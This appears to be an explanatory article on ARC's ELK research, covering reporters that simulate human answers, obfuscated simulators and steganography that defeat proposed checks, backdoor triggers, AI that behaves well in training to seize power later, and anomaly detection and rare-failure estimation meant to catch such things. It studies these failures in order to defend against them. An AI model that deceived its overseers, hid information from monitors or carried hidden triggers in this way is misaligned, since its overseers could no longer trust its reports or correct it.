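In the vault example, which used invented numbers, the translator had a complexity of 900 units and the simulator 400, and training minimised errors plus 0.01 times complexity. Suppose scrambling adds 50 units, and a reporter that fails the new test gets a penalty of 10.

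| Reporter | Errors | 0.01 × complexity | Test penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Obfuscated simulator | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The test works against the ordinary simulator, and training selects the translator. Once the obfuscated simulator is available, training selects it instead, and a larger penalty makes no difference because the obfuscated simulator never incurs it.

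The counterexample works only if translation is much more complex than simulation. In this example, training would favor the translator if scrambling took more than 500 units, or if the predictor were simple enough for a translator of 150 units. Unscrambling the simulator must also be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, or the second network could unscramble it. ARC thinks fairly simple scrambling would defeat the specific tests that entrants proposed.

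Gradient descent would also have to find the scrambled version. ARC compares finished reporters and doesn't show how training would produce this one, although a penalty on readable simulators would push training toward it. Under the worst-case standard, that possibility is enough to reject the proposal.

Some entrants proposed a related idea, which was to reward a reporter when its answers helped a second AI do something useful, such as guess the predictor's activations. Steganography, or hiding messages, defeats this idea because a simulator could pass on the information through its choice of words. If the developers allowed only "yes" and "no", it could hide the information in its answers to questions that people can't check. Twenty such answers could carry up to 20 bits.

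Developers could then require all the answers to be consistent with each other. The simulator would have to hide the information in its choice among complete stories that fit the footage. ARC wasn't sure that a simulator could do this with a realistic amount of computation. It treated the possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only such a simulator could defeat.

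These counterexamples defeat families of proposals. They don't show that every way of inspecting a reporter must fail.

### Scrambled weights

Cryptography provides a more general reason for doubt. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way to scramble a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always produce the same outputs and one of them is scrambled, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one it was. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, most cryptographers believe that any algorithm can be scrambled this way, including one embodied in a neural network.

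Suppose two predictors always predict the same footage, but one tracks the diamond and the other uses a method that never represents it. After both are scrambled, no practical analysis of their weights could reveal which one had tracked the diamond. A reporter would have little information beyond the predictor's outputs, and in the hardest cases those look the same whether or not the diamond is there.

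If such scrambling is possible, no efficient method that analyses only the finished weights can work for every possible network. Ordinary training seems unlikely to scramble a network this thoroughly by accident, but a method meant to work in the worst case can't assume that it won't.

ARC proposes to get around this by watching the network during training and recording new structure as it forms. Someone who watches a programmer write a program can learn how it works, even if the programmer scrambles it afterwards. Similarly, whenever the model learned a fact, the developers' system would record that fact and use it to estimate how the model will behave. If a harmful plan relied on chemistry that people don't know, the system would already have recorded that chemistry and could take it into account.

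ARC's researcher thinks all of a model's knowledge can probably be extracted in this way, but he has no proof. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

ARC itself had found a problem with a similar idea in 2022. Contest entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, hoping that each honest reporter would need only a small update to produce the next. ARC replied that a predictor might start using an entirely new method. In the Game of Life, for example, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor that follows individual cells might begin to track gliders as well, at first giving the predictions based on gliders little weight.

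The translator would immediately need a new part for gliders, even though they hardly affected the predictions yet. Simulating a person's answers might be simpler, so the reporter could end up reporting the predictor's cell-based knowledge accurately and simulating a person for the rest.

A system that records structure directly might avoid this, since it doesn't have to choose the simplest reporter at each step. It would still have to recognise the new method and work out what it represents, and Soares expects concepts to become unreadable at that point. The approach also requires access to the training process, so it would not help someone who has only a model's finished weights.

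## Why did ARC turn to heuristic explanations, and how far has it got?

Most entrants in the 2022 contest tried to train a better reporter, but ARC kept finding a bad reporter that would pass. By the end of that year ARC had put almost all its effort into a different approach. Researchers would look for the reason the predictor expects to see a diamond, then check whether that reason still holds in a new case, without training a reporter on human answers.

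ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) divides the plan into three steps: define formally what counts as an explanation, find explanations of important model behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour has the same explanation as the old ones. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. It had no simple argument that anyone could find the explanations, and called this the main technical risk.

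The explanations are "heuristic", meaning that they fall short of proof. They treat things as unrelated by default, and add a reason wherever the default gives the wrong answer. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so someone who assumes the two properties are unrelated will estimate that 1/24 of numbers have both. The true share is 1/12, and the estimate is too low because it ignores the fact that multiples of 4 and of 6 are all even. Among even numbers, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, so treating the properties as unrelated there gives 1/6 of even numbers, or 1/12 of all numbers.

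ARC settles for this weaker standard because nobody expects to prove that a predictor with a detailed model of physics will keep objects in place from one frame to the next. The explanation also doesn't have to be readable by people, and it could be as large as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it.

### The normal reason for a diamond

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the plan to the vault. The developers collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in place and really does. In these scenes the predictor's output follows a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent across several cameras and over time. One possible explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

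Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, they no longer pick up that light. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as abnormal. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

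In this scheme, people never answer questions about the scenes, so a human simulator has no answers to copy. People do have to supply training scenes that are free of tampering, or nearly so. For ARC's test, the developers choose a threshold somewhat above the share of these scenes they think might involve tampering. A new case raises an alarm if the explanation could drop the reason behind that case and still account for all the training cases except a share within the threshold.

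Some invented numbers show how this works, with a threshold of 0.1%.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Training set with thefts | Training set with almost none |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.98% |
| The AI stops a thief | 4.99% | 0.01% |
| Someone has tampered with the cameras | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the first training set, the explanation can leave out tampering but not the AI's defence, so only tampering raises an alarm. With the second, it can leave out both, so the AI's honest defence of the diamond looks as suspicious as a theft. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the two reasons are equally rare.

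ARC recognised this problem from the start, and it matters a great deal for ELK, which is meant to let an AI do things nobody has seen before. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gives the example of a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI shoots down with a swarm of its own. He finds it hard to believe that any definition would treat this as the usual reason for the diamond being safe and still flag a rigged camera. He suspects that even an unfamiliar drill might trigger a false alarm. Some colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger cases, but without a working algorithm they had little way to settle the disagreement.

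ARC's proposed remedy is to use several sensors. If the AI defends the diamond, the camera and the pressure plate under the diamond both look normal for the same reason, which is that the diamond is there. An AI that stole the diamond would have to fake each reading separately. If half of its actions were removed, the camera might show a diamond while the plate registered nothing, exposing the fraud. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but raises an objection that ARC had no answer to. An honest AI might have to protect the sensors from a robber who wants to tamper with them. If half of its actions were removed, the robber would get to one sensor but not the other, which would look just like fraud by the AI.

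ARC also hoped to catch an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Matolcsi doubts that such an AI's eventual betrayal would count as abnormal, since it would be acting for the same reason as it did in training. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested existing detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

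ARC hoped to find explanations by searching for them while the model trains. An explanation can be far more complicated than the rules of the system it describes. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, while a regularity on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if it appears often, and ARC reasoned that a search that uses no more compute than running the model should find a pattern that common.

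ARC also argued that its approach might fail here because no efficient method can tell safe plans from plans that rig the cameras, even given perfect labels. In that case, no amount of honest training data would produce a good reporter, and it would be doubtful whether the predictor "knew" about the tampering in the first place.

### From anomalies to rare failures

Explanations might also help to estimate how often a model will do something terrible. Developers who run 10,000 tests will probably see no catastrophe whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, so they can't tell from testing which it is. Rare failures matter because they can become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

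In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the chance that small language models produce outputs too rare to show up in random samples. One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for having selected them. The other, closer to ARC's programme, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates from it. The extrapolation methods did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling. ARC notes that searching for bad inputs fails in some theoretical cases.

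One such case, which Christiano has used for years, is an AI that behaves perfectly until someone shows it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can compute the factors today, so no search would find the trigger. ARC's approach also has trouble here because, as Matolcsi argues in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), any set of test inputs would contain the right factors with a probability so tiny that training against it would have no noticeable effect. Developers might try to extract the AI's own estimate of when the trigger will appear, but getting a model to reveal what it believes is the same problem ELK is meant to solve.

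### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC chose a more definite target of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in a million.

- Sampling the catastrophe directly: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so about 10¹⁸ samples.
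- Estimating each condition separately: 3 × 10⁶, or about three million samples.

The second method needs roughly 300 billion times fewer samples, but it depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent, which the explanation has to establish. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

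Matolcsi objects that such connections may exist in the world but not in the model. Suppose an AI turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. Multiplying these rates gives eight in a trillion, but people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and the AI's weights need not reflect that. ARC usually answered that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand this answer and says he still can't explain it.

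ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any network design there should be an estimator that takes the network's weights and an explanation not much longer than those weights. In about the time it takes to run the network N times, the estimator should predict the network's average output with a squared error no larger than

variance of the output / N,

which is what averaging N random samples would achieve. This has to hold on average over many questions about the same network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer. In a more practical version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training in about the time that training takes, which would roughly double the cost.

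The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and runs on a hundred of the inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred tested cases and give about 0.0001, unless the explanation provided a reason to expect the same result on other inputs. This is a sensible precaution with an AI that might behave well only when it is being tested, even though the estimate looks perverse.

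ARC aims only to match sampling because some computations have no structure to exploit. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### A result for random networks

The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to each number in the result. The researchers set the weights at random and estimated the network's average output on random inputs without running it.

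Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known statistics of the inputs. It uses these to estimate the means, variances and correlations of the numbers in the first layer, along with more complicated relationships among several numbers at a time. The results for the first layer then serve as the starting point for the second, and so on to the output. For a network with n numbers in each layer, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives these costs for an error of about ε, with the number of layers fixed:

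- Random sampling: proportional to n²/ε²
- Cumulant propagation: proportional to n/ε²

So the advantage grows with the width of the network. The theory doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the method to beat sampling, so the researchers also ran experiments. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare outputs. With the compute needed to draw 10,000 samples, they could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event with an error below 30%, while sampling would probably never produce the event.

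The method works less well as networks get deeper, and it often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware. ARC has since announced a contest to improve the algorithms, with prizes totalling at least $100,000, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

A more serious limit is that the networks are untrained. In a random network, the complicated relationships among many numbers are mostly too small to matter, so the algorithm can ignore them. Training can make a few of them very important, and the algorithm would then need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights, and ARC doesn't have one. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress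 on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, gives some idea of how much work remains. The largest model that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

### What happened to the vault

Michael Winer, the Alignment Research Center researcher who proposes recording a network's structure as it forms, described in 2026 how developers would use that record. They would turn it into advice for an estimator, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as "optional". He writes that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more hopeful, but it is mostly a low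 priority for now.

This matters for ELK because even an accurate estimate of catastrophes is of little use if the definition of a catastrophe is wrong. If a detector watches the vault's cameras and a thief has rigged them, the detector reports no theft, and a perfect estimator would correctly predict that report. Anomaly detection was the part of the plan that dealt with this problem. ARC believes its methods can eventually handle a detector that a smarter model could fool, but its published results are about estimation. Winer himself says that training an AI to make the world good, rather than just to make the user think it is good, is a real technical problem, and that the question of what to align an AI to is the most neglected part of the agenda.

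In June 2026 ARC's home page still referred readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, and said ARC was currently working on outperforming random sampling. So ELK remains part of the motivation, though ARC no longer pursues most of the report's approaches.

### Barack Obama, the apple and the Moon

Matolcsi's deepest doubt came from seeing no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may leave unexplained. A language model that reads "Barack" will often continue with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network, so an explanation has to treat the link between the two words as a brute fact about the training data. But if "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" may also be treated as a brute fact, the explanation will miss the deception it was meant to find.

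A related difficulty is deciding where to direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewarded such improvements could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything to do with deception. ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans, and one of its researchers conceded that no realistic use of heuristic explanations in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts.

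Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC. He now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept brute facts only about the data from outside. ARC had once been prepared to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, which worried him because ARC might then have treated the model's honesty as one too. Under the new plan, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing its queen reduces a chess-playing model's chances of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games.

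He would prefer the simplest facts about the data that account for the model's performance. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify. He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation, since a single explanation roughly as large as the network would cover its structure, and the estimator could deal with unimportant details by running for longer. ARC still has to choose which outside facts to learn, and he wants roughly the ones the AI has learned, so the apple and the Moon could presumably stay separate, as they are in the model.

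This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line much better than ARC could in 2025, but Christiano accepts that it makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps. The idea about brute facts is also untested, and he expects to test it only once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

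Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, at first rejected the basic idea but later partly accepted it. He had thought ARC was confusing two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical modelling. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that explaining a program can require both. For example, a program might always output zero because it checks cases of a mathematical conjecture that happens to be true, or because a random-looking part of it is very unlikely to output anything else. If surprising behaviour always has some such reason, it is worth looking for a common language to express those reasons.

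But Vaintrob still expects any fully general version to fail, either because some true statements have no proof or because cryptography can hide why a statement is true, as with scrambled weights. He doubts that the approach will help against deception hidden by cryptography, and would rather ARC studied particular systems closely. The work on random networks is closer to this than a universal theory of explanation would be, though ARC still hopes to extend it to every network.

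### Two bets

Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. People have discovered many phenomena by hand and then explained them by hand, so he hopes gradient descent, which finds much more complex behaviour, can find the explanations too. He gives this second bet less than even odds.

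He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. To do so, it would have to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and predict behaviour too rare to find by sampling. It would also have to do this before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi says ARC's staff usually gave odds of 10–20% when he worked there, which he thought much too high.

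Including smaller benefits, Christiano estimates that the next few years of ARC's work will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that a good result for one small organisation. Because ARC's bets are now specific enough to be proved wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months if it is going to fail.
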